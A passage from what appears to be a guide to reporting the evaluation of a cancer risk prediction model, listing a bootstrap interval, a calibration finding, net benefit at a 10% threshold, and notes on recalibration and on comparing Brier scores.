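| Interval | 0.412 to 0.527 (95%, from 1,000 bootstrap samples) |
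| Calibration plot | Curve above the diagonal almost throughout; 23% more cancers than forecast |
| Decision, if there is one | Net benefit 0.443 at a 10% threshold; 0.428 for operating on everyone |

For the recalibrated forecasts, the second entry would be "α and β fitted to the same 894 women". A comparison of two models would also include the paired difference in their Brier scores, with an interval for that difference.
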